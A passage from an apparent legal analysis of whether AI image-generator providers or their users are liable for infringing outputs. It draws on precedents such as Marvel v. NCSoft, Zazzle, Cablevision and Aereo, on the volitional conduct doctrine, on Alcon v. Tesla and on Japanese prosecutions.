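Other courts, including the Australian High Court in Moorhouse's case, have accepted copies made as a test. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a portrait company sent an investigator to a photo lab, which copied the company's portraits for him. The lab argued that the company had consented, but the Eighth Circuit disagreed because sending someone to catch an infringer isn't permission to infringe.

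The American rulings are easier to reconcile by looking at who made the copy. The photo lab copied the portraits itself, whereas Marvel's side designed the game characters. A studio's test images should therefore count for more if a court decides that the provider makes the output. If the court decides that the user makes it, the studio will need evidence of what other users did. Either way, test prompts are useful evidence of what a generator can produce and how easily.

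#### The takedown notices and the settlement

Marvel also sent NCSoft notices demanding that it remove characters. Marvel named two characters but did not say which servers they were on, so NCSoft removed characters with those names from every server, and some players who had done nothing wrong lost their heroes. NCSoft countersued, alleging that Marvel had knowingly sent false notices, including some about characters that Marvel had created. In August 2005 Klausner let that claim continue (Goldman 2005, *City of Heroes Lawsuit*). He also rejected Marvel's argument that only a "passive" and "innocent" company can count as an online service provider.

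That October, fourteen scholars, including the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Rebecca Tushnet, supported NCSoft in Tyre and Lastowka's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities of Amici Curiae* (2005). They compared the tool to colored pencils and called it "a high-tech crayon box". Their example was a 14-year-old fan of Marvel's Phoenix who draws the character in school notebooks, sews a costume and then makes a heroine called Pyra Phoenix in the game. They saw no reason for the law to treat the game heroine differently from the drawings and the costume. They also argued that an outfit on a real player's avatar isn't a fictional character, and that players would usually have a fair use defense.

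The fair use argument is the stronger of the two. If the avatar argument were accepted, anyone could avoid character copyright by putting a real person behind the character, which seems too easy.

Marvel and NCSoft settled before a court decided whether the character creator was lawful. EFF's *Marvel v. NCSoft*, an online case file, dates the settlement to December 14, 2005, five days before the scheduled hearing. NCSoft said it didn't have to change the character creator. The other terms are secret, though Patent Arcade's *Case* speculates that Marvel may have received money. An AI company can cite the case for the ruling on Marvel's exhibits, but not as a decision that a character-creation tool is lawful.

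The crayon comparison also fit this game better than it would fit an image generator. The menu offered masks, claws and capes, many of them stock parts of superhero costumes. To make Wolverine, a player had to know what he looked like and choose the right pieces, or happen on the combination by luck.

### Print-on-demand companies

Zazzle prints user-uploaded pictures on shirts, mugs and posters. Like an image generator, it makes something only when a customer asks, and software handles most of the work. In *Greg Young Publishing v. Zazzle* (2017), an art publisher sued the company because users had uploaded paintings without permission. Zazzle argued that its users were responsible.

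Judge Stephen Wilson, of the federal court in Los Angeles, held Zazzle liable for direct infringement. Zazzle made the products itself, rather than only hosting pictures or helping other businesses sell their goods. Automating the process didn't excuse it, because a company that automates a factory still controls it. Wilson thought a safe harbor could cover displaying users' pictures on Zazzle's website, but not making and selling products that carried them. A jury later awarded the publisher $460,800. In 2020 a federal court in New York also denied the safe harbor to RageOn, another print-on-demand company.

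The Zazzle ruling is probably the most useful of the older American precedents for film studios. The court held Zazzle liable for copying paintings it had neither chosen nor drawn. A studio can argue that its case against an AI provider is stronger, because the provider also supplies much of the picture. The provider's best reply is that Zazzle sold physical goods. Zazzle chose the blank shirts, printed them and mailed them, whereas a generator returns a file to the person who requested it. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse.

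### How a generator compares

The table compares these tools with the three example requests from the start of the report. The fifth column shows whether an owner who never sells a machine can still control its use.

| Tool | Who supplies the protected expression | Who operates the machine | Who picks the content | Control after sale or during use | Who was held liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
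| Pencil | Artist | Artist | Artist | No | No known ruling on the maker |
| Copy shop, United States | Professor, who hands over the readings | Shop staff | Professor | Yes | Shop |
| Library copier, Australia | Library's books | Library user | Library user | Yes | University |
| Library copier, Canada | Library's books | Library user | Library user | Little, according to the court | Nobody |
| Twin-deck tape recorder | Owner of the cassette | Buyer | Buyer | No | Not the maker; home users were not sued |
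| Video recorder | Television station | Viewer | Viewer | No | Nobody |
| *City of Heroes* | Player, using the game's parts | Player, on the company's servers | Player | Yes | Nobody; the case settled |
| Zazzle | User who uploads the picture | Zazzle | User | Yes | Zazzle |
| Generator, "Darth Vader" | Mostly the model | User starts it; provider's computers run it | User | Yes | Unsettled |
| Generator, "archaeologist with a whip and a fedora" | Model | Same | User picks the type; model adds the likeness | Yes | Unsettled |
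| Generator, uploaded character in a new pose | User, with additions from the model | Same | User | Yes | Unsettled |

The American companies that lost had all made the copies for their customers. Control doesn't explain every result, because both libraries kept their copiers on the premises and only the Australian one lost. Choosing the content doesn't explain the results either, because customers did that in almost every case. The American pattern favors the studios if they can show that a generator makes the picture for the user, and it favors the provider if the user operates the machine.

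In *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Goranin (2025) considers how well the copy-shop and photocopier comparisons fit AI. He proposes a jury instruction and explores whether a developer's precautions against infringement should count in its favor.

### Where the pencil comparison holds and where it fails

Like earlier copying and drawing tools, AI generators have many lawful uses. People use them for landscapes, logos, birthday cards and characters of their own, and a rule that made every provider liable for every misuse could take away a tool that most people use lawfully. As with those tools, the user often causes the problem. Somebody who asks for Darth Vader by name, puts the picture on shirts and sells them has made the important decisions, and the provider may know nothing about the shirts.

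The comparison between AI tools and earlier drawing software is strongest when the user supplies the drawing. If an artist uploads a sketch of Darth Vader and asks the software to clean up the lines, the provider is in much the same position as the maker of Photoshop. Even then, the Zazzle ruling shows that a company can be liable for copying what a user uploaded.

The comparison between an AI tool and a pencil fails because a pencil contributes nothing to Vader's appearance. Someone who has never seen *Star Wars* can't draw him with a pencil but can get a detailed picture by typing his name into an AI tool. The archaeologist request weakens the comparison further, because a pencil won't turn a general idea into Indiana Jones when the artist has someone else in mind.

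A better analogy might be a pencil sold with thousands of stencils, including one of Vader's helmet. The seller would have a good defense for the pencil but a poor one for that stencil. An AI provider could answer that nobody deliberately added Vader to the model, which learned his design from a huge collection of pictures. That could help against a claim of contributory infringement, but it would help less if a court found that the provider had made the copy itself, since a direct infringer can be liable without knowing that it infringed.

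Midjourney also has a different relationship with its customers than a pencil maker does. A pencil maker is paid once and never learns what the customer drew. Midjourney charges $10 to $120 a month, with faster generation at the higher prices, and its Explore page shows subscribers pictures that other people have generated. It can refuse a prompt or remove a picture, which a pencil maker cannot do, so the absence of lawsuits against pencil makers is weak evidence of what courts should expect from an AI company.

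## Whether the provider itself makes the copy

The copy shops' employees ran the machines, but Midjourney can argue that a user who asks for Darth Vader makes the picture, using Midjourney's equipment. American courts settle such disputes with the volitional conduct requirement, under which a defendant is directly liable only if its own act caused the copy.

The term "volitional" is confusing because the requirement has little to do with intent. A provider that made the picture can be liable even if it did not know that anyone had asked for Vader.

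### How courts built the requirement

The requirement comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, posted writings by the religion's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an online discussion group. The copyright owners sued Erlich and Netcom, the company that connected his bulletin board to the internet. Netcom's computers had automatically copied his posts and kept them for 11 days. Judge Ronald Whyte accepted that an infringer need not be at fault, but he still required "some element of volition or causation". He found none, because Netcom had only run a system that someone else used to make copies, much like the owner of a photocopier that the public can use.

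Whyte was worried about where liability would end. The Ninth Circuit had recently held that loading software into a computer's memory makes a copy of it, so every computer that passed on Erlich's posts had arguably copied them too. Goranin explains the volition requirement as a response to the harshness of that rule. Whyte still let the owners pursue a claim that Netcom had contributed to Erlich's infringement.

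In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), users of LoopNet's website for commercial property listings uploaded photographs that belonged to CoStar. A LoopNet employee briefly checked each picture and accepted or rejected it, but the Fourth Circuit held that LoopNet was still not a direct infringer. Under the court's test, the defendant's conduct must have a connection to the copying "sufficiently close and causal" to conclude that the machine's owner itself infringed. The court compared the employee to a guard who turns away customers trying to photocopy obviously copyrighted works. AI companies can use this comparison to argue that filtering prompts and outputs doesn't make them responsible for the pictures that get through.

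The Second Circuit went further in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). Cablevision, a cable company, offered customers a video recorder that kept their recordings on the company's computers instead of in a box at home. Owners of the programs argued that Cablevision was therefore making the copies. Judge John Walker disagreed, writing that with an ordinary video recorder, "the person who actually presses the button" makes the recording. He saw no reason to treat a remote recorder differently. Cablevision chose which channels customers could record, but he did not think that choice was connected closely enough to the copying to make Cablevision the one who made the copies. He said the copy shops were different because their customers had asked a human employee to make the copies.

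Two other parts of Walker's opinion matter for AI. He noted that Cablevision had less control over what customers could record than over its video-on-demand service, where it chose each program. He also left open whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else made it.

The Supreme Court did not rule on the volition requirement in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), though it could have. Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet. When a subscriber picked a program, Aereo's system tuned a tiny antenna for that person alone, saved a separate copy and streamed it a few seconds later. Aereo argued it only supplied equipment. Six justices held that Aereo itself performed the programs, because it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had meant the 1976 Copyright Act to cover. They didn't mention volition, though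 they said a user's role in choosing content might matter for other kinds of service.

Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent is more useful for AI cases. He contrasted a self-service copy shop with a video-on-demand service such as Netflix. Both respond automatically to customers, but the copy shop's customers choose what to copy, while Netflix chooses in advance which films to offer. Scalia thought Netflix's choice was enough for direct liability. He put Aereo with the copy shop because Aereo gave access to whatever was on the air, like a copy shop that gives its customers a library card.

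Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, later argued that *Aereo* had abolished the volition requirement. It was suing Giganews, which sold access to Usenet, the network of discussion groups that had carried Erlich's posts. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument. It explained that volition means proximate cause, a cause important enough to justify legal responsibility, rather than an "act of willing or choosing". Giganews was not the proximate cause of the infringement because users had uploaded the photographs and its computers only stored and delivered them.

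Two years later, in *VHT v. Zillow*, the same court said that a plaintiff can show causation with evidence that the defendant exercised control beyond the general operation of its website, selected the material, or instigated the copying. The studios sued Midjourney and MiniMax in California, so they will probably have to meet this version of the test.

### Pressing the button or causing the copy

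In *Looking for "the Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, Clarida (2024) argues that the Second Circuit has turned a phrase about video recorders into a bad rule. His main example is *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022). William Sagan bought a collection of unlicensed concert recordings, chose which ones to sell online and told his chief technology officer to digitize them. The court held that Sagan could not be directly liable because there was no evidence that he had pressed the button himself. Clarida prefers a 2012 First Circuit decision that held an archbishop directly liable for telling a colleague to post infringing texts on his website. The First Circuit's result makes more sense, since the Second Circuit's rule lets people avoid direct liability by telling someone else to make the copies.

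Clarida would apply the ordinary law of causation, which holds only some of the people who contribute to a harm responsible for it. On his account, Cablevision helped cause its customers' recordings, but each customer then made an independent decision that relieved Cablevision of responsibility. Lawyers call such a decision an intervening cause. Clarida illustrates it with a 1908 Arkansas case in which a mining company left blasting caps where a ten-year-old found them. His parents let him keep the caps, and one injured a school friend. The court held that the parents' decision relieved the company of liability.

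This theory explains most of the results, but courts would hold many more companies directly liable than they do now if they strictly applied the New York jury instruction that Clarida quotes. Under that instruction, another person's act relieves the defendant only if a reasonable person would not have foreseen it. Cablevision foresaw that customers would record programs, since it built the service for that purpose. A provider can just as easily foresee requests for Darth Vader.

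Judges also disagree about what "volition" means. In *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019), Judge Jon Newman argued that it is causation under another name. Walker, who had written the Cablevision opinion, insisted that the two are different and that discussing proximate cause would add confusion. Polyvore's users clipped pictures from other websites, and its software automatically made extra copies in several sizes. Although Walker is the judge most closely associated with asking who pressed the button, he thought Polyvore might be directly liable for the extra copies because no user had requested them.

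Copyhype, a blog about copyright law, argues that courts should abandon the button test. It cites Robert Denicola's *Volition and Copyright Infringement* (2016) for the criticism that volition is at best an unnecessary and imprecise synonym for proximate cause. Its own main objection is that courts look for the last person to act and ignore what the company did to design the system, run it and make money from the copying. Its approach would still protect a company like Netcom that copies whatever passes through its network.

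Goranin defends the requirement but also treats it as a matter of proximate cause, so he and the critics disagree less than it seems. He thinks the requirement usefully complements fair use and secondary liability but can't decide an AI case on its own. His proposed jury instruction would put the question to jurors. That seems sensible, because a judge can't tell from a complaint whether a costume came from the prompt, an upload or the model.

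His interest in developers' precautions is harder to fit into the test. Under strict liability, a careful defendant is normally as liable as a careless one if each caused the harm. A filter could still be evidence of how much control the provider has. That evidence could count for or against the provider, since a company that can block Vader but chooses not to has more control than one that can't.

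### The argument that the user makes the picture

Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, made this argument in detail after *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* sued it in December 2025 over answers that allegedly reproduced their articles. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) states that when a user submits a question, software retrieves relevant material from the web and passes it, along with the question, to a language model, which writes the answer without any employee's involvement. Perplexity argues that Cablevision also chose the available programs and built a system specifically to copy them, and the Second Circuit still held that the customer made the copies.

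An image provider can make most of the same argument. The user decides to request a picture, names Vader, describes the scene and submits the prompt. The provider's computers then respond as they would to a request for a landscape. An article in the National Law Review suggests that the end user might be liable because the user's volitional conduct produced the output.

The provider can also cite a Ninth Circuit case, *Fox v. Dish Network* (2014). Dish offered a recorder with a feature that saved the four major networks' entire prime-time schedule every night once a customer turned it on. Dish chose the networks and how long the recordings stayed available, but the court agreed with the trial judge that the customer made the copies, because the recorder made them only in response to the customer's command. A user who asks an AI tool for Darth Vader by name selects more of what is copied than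 Dish's customer did.

However, the precedents about recorders don't cover requests for a picture that doesn't exist yet. Every program on the Dish recorder existed before the customer recorded it, and the recorder added nothing. The newspapers' test prompts likewise asked Perplexity for particular articles. A user who asks for a picture of Vader repairing a bicycle leaves almost all of its details to the provider's system.

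### The argument that the provider makes the picture

A copyright owner can argue from the training data that an AI company, like Netflix and unlike a copy shop, supplies content as well as a machine. But Scalia's point about Netflix was that it picks its films, and he required an act directed at specific works. A developer that collects pictures from the web in bulk hasn't picked Darth Vader in that sense. Scalia's comparison to a copy shop that gives its patrons a library card may be closer, although that shop's machine doesn't draw new pictures from the books.

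The copyright owner would have a better argument against a company that deliberately collected film stills or tuned its model on a particular studio's characters. The argument is weaker against a provider that rents another firm's model, because that provider chose the model but not the pictures used to train it.

The provider also designs and operates the service, but this gives the copyright owner only limited help, because Cablevision won even though its staff kept its system running around the clock. The internet law blog internetcases, however, suggests based on *Aereo* that the operator of a system built specifically to produce the infringing result can be liable even if a user presses the button first. Most image generators have too many lawful uses to fit that description, but one sold mainly as a way to make new *Star Wars* scenes might fit it.

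The owner's best evidence is probably the detail the user never specified. A useful precedent is *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016). The company stored people's music online, and its software automatically fetched album covers to go with the songs. The Second Circuit upheld a verdict that the company had directly infringed the copyrights in the covers, because its system had retrieved them without a request from the user. Perplexity itself cites the case for the rule that such a system can create direct liability.

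The copyright owner could say that Vader's helmet and chest panel are like those album covers, since the user typed only a name. The provider would answer that anybody who asks for Darth Vader is asking for his helmet. That is a good answer for Vader but not for Indiana Jones, because the user in the archaeologist example never mentioned him. It also doesn't help the provider that nobody at the company wanted the system to draw Indiana Jones, because volition under *Giganews* is about what caused the copy, and a system can cause a copy that its provider didn't want.

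### Whether both can be direct infringers

The Copyright Act applies to "anyone who violates" an exclusive right, and its wording doesn't limit a copy to a single maker. Tort law allows several people to be responsible for the same harm. Clarida describes a New York case in which a passenger urged the driver to follow a drunk driver and get the license plate number. The chase ended in the drunk driver's death, and the court refused to dismiss the claim against the passenger even though he hadn't been driving. New York jurors may also find a cause substantial even if they assign it a fairly small share of the responsibility.

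On that approach, a user could be liable for choosing Vader and the provider for supplying his appearance. This fits the facts better than looking for one maker, and Walker's opinion did not rule it out. But it would make users strictly liable alongside a much richer company, even users who had no protected character in mind. A court could avoid the worst results by finding that a user who typed "archaeologist" contributed too little to the likeness of Indiana Jones to count as a cause.

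The user and the provider can also infringe different rights. Even if the user made the Vader picture, the provider would have trouble denying that it displayed the picture if its staff chose it for a public gallery or an advertisement. If software adds every new output to the gallery, the provider could again argue that an automated process is not its own act.

### Why *Cox* raised the stakes

Scalia wrote that the purpose of the volition requirement was "to channel the claims against [companies] into the correct analytical track". A company that had not made the copy might still be secondarily liable for helping the person who did. The Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling has since narrowed secondary liability, which makes it harder for a copyright owner who loses on volition to win that way instead. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) explains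 that knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough for contributory liability.

Perplexity now uses both defenses. It says users cause the infringing answers, and MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026) reports that it also relies on *Cox* to defeat the newspapers' contributory claims. If both arguments succeed, the newspapers could challenge the outputs only through a vicarious claim, which Perplexity also disputes, or by suing the users. They could still sue over Perplexity's copying of their articles to build its service, which its motion didn't challenge.

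The law professor Guy Rub, whom Copyhype quotes, expects copyright owners to rely more on direct liability after *Cox* and to challenge the volition requirement. Copyhype argues that courts should reconsider the requirement because they developed it when secondary liability was easier to prove. But *Cox* didn't change who makes a recording or a picture. A judge who called the provider the maker only to give the owner somebody to sue would in effect be undoing the Supreme Court's decision. Copyhype's better argument is that the button test was wrong from the start. *Cox* makes any such mistake more harmful to copyright owners, but it isn't evidence that the test was wrong.

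### Authors and copiers

In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office said, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, that prompts alone generally give users too little control over the output to count as its authors. This position seems to help the owners. One of the Office's examples was a prompt for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, coloring or pose, and the picture included an unrequested human hand.

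Users' limited control over the picture doesn't rule out treating them as the only people who made it, because authoring a work and causing a copy are different tests. Somebody who photocopies a novel has made a copy but is not an author, because the copy contains nothing original. Similarly, a user could cause an infringing picture of Vader without contributing anything that copyright would protect.

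The reply is correct, but a person using a photocopier has more control than a person writing a prompt. Someone who puts a page on the glass determines exactly what the machine will copy, and the only reason they aren't an author is that the copy isn't original. By contrast, the Copyright Office denied authorship to people who write prompts because they don't control the expression in the output. Control also matters to causation, so this lack of control is evidence that the user may not be the only copier, although the Office's conclusion doesn't prove that the user isn't one. That evidence is weaker when the user names Vader, because the name largely determines what he will look like.

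Clarida worries that courts could end up with infringements that have no direct infringer, much as a picture can have no human author. A company might argue that the AI made the copy and even chose what to copy. He proposes treating the company like someone who keeps wild animals or works with dynamite, whom courts hold strictly liable for the harm regardless of volition. This would solve the problem, but it would also make providers responsible for nearly everything their systems do, which is hard to reconcile with *Cartoon Network*. His more modest proposal, to ask who proximately caused the copy, would be easier for a court to adopt.

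### What courts have decided about AI outputs

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether the user or the provider engages in the volitional conduct that produces an AI output. Some direct infringement claims over outputs have survived, but the disputes in those cases were about other issues.

In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT's summaries of their books, including novels by George R.R. Martin. OpenAI had argued that the summaries weren't similar enough to the books, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025). Perplexity says that nobody had raised volition with Stein. Two months later, he ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims by the publisher Ziff Davis. His *Opinion and Order* (2025) lists the claims in that motion, and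 the direct infringement claim over outputs is not among them. OpenAI may have left it out for tactical reasons, since telling a court that its customers are the infringers would gain it little goodwill.

In May 2026 a judge in California let the studios' direct infringement claims against MiniMax continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the studios alleged that outputs contained costumes and other details "beyond what was specified in the prompt", but it reports no ruling on volition. The allegation shows that the studios are already preparing to argue that MiniMax itself makes the copy, because its outputs include details users didn't request.

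Judges could rule on volition in suits against Perplexity. The company raised the issue against Encyclopaedia Britannica in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025), and made a similar argument about automated answers in a later suit by CNN, as Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports. Judge Stein could also rule on it. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* says that OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organizations asked him in September 2026 to decide central questions of liability without a jury.

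Even if Perplexity wins on volition, that might not settle the question for image generators. The newspapers complain about answers that repeat existing articles, so Perplexity's service looks more like Cablevision's recorder than a tool that draws new pictures.

### The three requests

The provider has a reasonable defense when a user asks for Darth Vader by name. Under a literal button test, the user made the picture. A judge in California would more likely ask whether the provider did anything beyond operating its system. The copyright owner would point to the training and to everything in the picture that the prompt didn't describe, while the provider would cite *Dish* and argue that the user selected the character. The existing cases probably favor the provider slightly, but they all involve machines that reproduced what somebody else had put in. A judge who sees the model as a source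 of content rather than just equipment could find that the provider made the copy, or hold both the provider and the user liable.

The provider's position is much weaker when the user asks for "an archaeologist with a whip and a fedora" and gets Indiana Jones. The user submitted the prompt but did not choose the character. Walker's comments about Polyvore and the ruling on MP3tunes both suggest that a company can be the direct infringer of material its system adds without the user asking for it. The provider could reply that it didn't choose Indiana Jones either, and that the user's words started the process. But its system supplied the likeness, and excusing both parties would leave no direct infringer.

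When a user **uploads a character and asks for a new pose**, the upload and the new image are separate copies. The user makes the first, and a provider that merely stores it is in much the same position as Netcom or LoopNet. The new image is a harder question because neither of those companies drew anything. The provider can argue that the user chose the character and supplied his appearance, which should usually give it a stronger defense than it has for a text prompt. The defense is weaker where the model correctly fills in something the upload didn't show, such as the back of Vader's costume, because the owner could again compare that detail to the album covers.

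## When the user is the infringer

Copyright law treats generating a picture of Darth Vader, saving it, posting it and selling it on a shirt as separate acts. As of March 2026, no court had yet decided whether a user is liable for an infringing AI output, according to the National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026). For generating and saving, lawyers can only extrapolate from older cases. The law on publishing and selling infringing copies is much clearer, and it applies no matter who made the picture.

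### What a user risks at each step

Typing "Darth Vader" into a prompt copies no protected expression, because copyright doesn't protect a name alone. A user who uploads a still from a film, however, has reproduced part of the film before the tool returns anything.

The generated picture may infringe the rights to reproduce and adapt the character. Whether the user is responsible depends on volitional conduct, meaning whose act caused the copy. In *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?*, Pager would look mainly at the prompt and the intent behind it. On this view, a user who intends to get expression from a particular work, and gets it, is a direct infringer. The user can argue that a prompt gives little control over the output, but according to the National Law Review, this defense is weaker when the user designed the prompt to draw out a protected work.

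The defense also gets weaker as the user does more with the picture. A user who downloads it makes another copy. Posting it copies it to a website and displays it to the public. Someone who prints it on shirts and sells them is reproducing and distributing it, much as they would be if a freelancer had drawn it.

| Step | Exclusive right | Can the user blame the provider? | Fair use, if the picture makes no comment on the character |
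| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing a text prompt | Normally none | No need | Not needed |
| Uploading a picture of the character | Reproduction | No | Depends on the purpose |
| Receiving the output | Reproduction, adaptation | Perhaps | Fairly likely if private |
| Saving it | Reproduction | Hardly | Fairly likely if private |
| Posting it publicly | Reproduction, display, and performance if it is a video | No | Uncertain for a fan, unlikely for a business |
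| Selling it | Reproduction, distribution | No | Unlikely |

Copying for private use is not automatically fair use. In 2005 the Seventh Circuit upheld an award of $22,500, or $750 for each of 30 songs, against Cecilia Gonzalez, who had downloaded the songs at home and said she was sampling them before deciding what to buy. A private picture of Vader is easier to defend because few people would treat one generated picture as a substitute for a *Star Wars* film, whereas Gonzalez had complete copies of songs that were for sale.

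If a court decided that the provider alone made the picture, the copyright owner could still try to hold the user secondarily liable for the provider's infringement. According to the National Law Review, this is unlikely to work because the user only receives the output and has no authority over the model. But inducement still counts as contributory infringement after *Cox*, and a user who asks for Darth Vader is arguably encouraging the provider to copy the character. The owner would rarely need this theory against a user who had also published the picture.

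### The user who didn't ask for the character

A user who asks for "an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora" may get an image of Indiana Jones and put it on a poster without recognizing him. The usual justification for holding an unknowing user liable is that the copyright owner did nothing wrong either, and the publisher at least had a chance to check for copying. This is less convincing for AI outputs because a user can't inspect the training data. A reverse image search might identify Indiana Jones, but it would be less reliable for an obscure character in a new pose.

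A user who never mentioned Indiana Jones can still deny having caused the picture, but that argument doesn't cover the poster.

Ignorance helps more with damages. A user who didn't know they were infringing is unlikely to face the higher range for willful infringement, though a copyright notice on published copies usually rules out the reduced $200 rate for innocent infringement. Gonzalez lost on this point even though the files she downloaded had no notices, because the CDs sold in shops did. Someone who generated Indiana Jones by accident would probably lose too, but someone who generated a character from a little-known webcomic would have a better chance.

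If the user keeps selling the poster after reading a letter from the copyright owner, a court could easily find the later sales willful.

### When only the model had seen the character

If a user has never seen the webcomic but the model was trained on it, the law is unsettled on whether that training counts as the user's access to the work.

The owner's best authority is *Pye v. Mitchell* (1978), in which the Ninth Circuit said that a defendant can be liable for copying from a third party who had copied from the plaintiff. The National Law Review suggests that the same reasoning may cover a user whose output derives from copyrighted training data. Courts ask about access to rule out coincidence, which is unlikely if the webcomic was in the training data and the picture closely matches its heroine.

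The user can reply that a person who copies from an intermediary at least knows he is copying something, while this user saw no drawing until the tool returned one. Treating the model's exposure as the user's would also nearly abolish the access requirement, because large models train on much of the public web. Pager uses the training data to decide whether the AI system is liable, and the prompt to decide whether the user is.

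Both arguments are partly right. The training data can show that the picture derives from the webcomic, but not that the user, rather than the provider, caused the copying. If the user then prints the picture, there is no doubt about who did the copying, because the user has plainly copied a picture that was itself a copy. The owner must still prove substantial similarity. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit abandoned a rule that had let owners prove less similarity when they had strong evidence of access, partly because almost everything is now accessible online.

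Japanese law has a similar requirement. Infringement there requires both similarity to the existing work and "reliance" on it, as Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025) explain in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in 2024 guidance that reliance is generally presumed when the work was in the training data, even if the user had never heard of it. This presumption is close to the American owner's argument, but the guidance doesn't bind Japanese courts.

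### *Alcon v. Tesla*

The most prominent American suit against a business accused of using an AI image arose from Tesla's robotaxi launch on October 10, 2024, at a Warner Bros. studio in Burbank, California. According to ABC News' *'Blade Runner 2049' producers sue Elon Musk and Tesla over AI image*, a screen showed a man in a long coat looking over a ruined, orange-tinted city while Musk said, "I love Blade Runner, but I don't know if we want that future." The image stayed up for 11 seconds, according to the magazine Reason (2026).

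Alcon Entertainment, which produced *Blade Runner 2049*, sued Tesla, Musk and Warner Bros. Discovery less than two weeks later. It said it had refused, hours before the event, a request to use the film's imagery, and that the defendants then fed pictures from the film into an AI generator to get around the refusal.

Judge George Wu, of the federal court in Los Angeles, made Alcon rewrite its complaint more than once. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, he was inclined in a tentative April 2025 ruling to let the direct infringement claim proceed against Tesla and Musk but not against Warner Bros. Discovery, which had no role in the alleged use of the image.

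In February 2026 Judge Wu refused to dismiss the claim against Tesla and Musk. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes two theories of infringement. The first is that the image on the screen was too similar to the film. The second is that the defendants literally copied a publicity still, or even the whole film, to make the image. Wu found the second theory plausible because the pictures had general similarities, Tesla had received a high-resolution copy of the still, and Musk's company xAI runs an image generator, Grok. The defendants argued that copying at an intermediate stage doesn't count as infringement if the final picture is different. Wu disagreed, noting that similar claims against AI companies were going ahead.

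If this second theory succeeds, a user who uploads a reference picture could be liable for the upload even when the output looks different enough to be lawful on its own.

Wu also declined to decide fair use before the parties had gathered evidence. Alcon said that car brands bid to be associated with the film and that it was discussing an exclusive deal with one of them, so an unlicensed appearance at a car launch could leave Alcon with less to sell.

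In its answer of March 5, 2026, Tesla denied copying the film (Tesla, 2026). It said that its employees made the image in Photoshop from a stock photo licensed from Adobe, so Alcon still has to prove its allegation that AI was used. Tesla also pleaded fair use, the First Amendment and innocence, and argued that any loss amounted to the fee for licensing a clip. Its claim that the use was "non-commercial" seems hard to defend because the image was shown at a product launch. A much better argument is that a lone figure in front of a ruined city is a standard science fiction image.

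Alcon settled with Warner Bros. Discovery in November 2026 on undisclosed terms, and its suit against Tesla and Musk continues, according to Zazoom's *Blade Runner 2049* (2026), an Italian news digest. Wu based the February ruling on the still and the film as a whole, so it gives little guidance on when a character is protected.

Reason magazine warned that the February ruling would make suits over generative AI harder to dismiss and that legal costs would deter people from using the technology. The concern is reasonable, but few users will share the facts of this case: the defendant had asked for a license, been refused, and kept a high-resolution copy of the picture, and its chief executive also controls an image generator.

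### Other suits and prosecutions

Suits against users are rare, and the known cases mostly involve people who sold or advertised something. *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the basketball player sued the makers of a betting app in November 2026 for using AI images of him in their marketing. His claim concerns his likeness, not copyright, but he too sued the business that published the images.

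The clearest cases involving characters are criminal cases in Japan. SoraNews24 (2025) reported in January that two men faced charges for selling AI-generated posters of characters from *Evangelion*, *Yu-Gi-Oh!* and older anime through an online auction site. Investigators said one had earned about 10 million yen ($63,700) in less than a year and the other 5.7 million yen. Both admitted the accusations. Japanese publishers usually tolerate fans who sell small batches of their own drawings at conventions, but these two men were running a business.

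A year later an Osaka court convicted a man who had used AI to colorize *Godzilla* and other black-and-white films and sold them on DVD. He received 18 months in prison, suspended for three years, and a fine of 500,000 yen. CODA's *名作モノクロ映画のカラー化海賊版 DVD 販売者に有罪判決* (2026), a press release from a Japanese anti-piracy group, calls it the country's first conviction for AI-related infringement of a general (non-pornographic) film. The man admitted that he knew he was infringing and continued for the money. He was altering whole films, so the case is closer to ordinary DVD piracy than to one where a user infringes by typing a prompt.

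In another Japanese case, from November 2025, the AI user was the alleged victim, not the alleged infringer. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2026* (2026), police referred a man to prosecutors for reproducing images that someone else had made with Stable Diffusion. The police considered the images copyrighted because their creator had given detailed instructions and entered more than 20,000 prompts.

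Copyright owners have practical reasons to leave most users alone. They rarely learn about pictures that users keep private, and an award against one fan may not cover the cost of the lawsuit. A suit against the AI provider could stop millions of pictures at once. If a fan posts one picture of Elsa, the owner is much more likely to complain and have the website remove it than to sue.

### Who pays under the contract

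A provider's terms of service can't take away a copyright owner's right to sue, because the owner never agreed to them. But the terms can determine whether the user or the provider ultimately pays.

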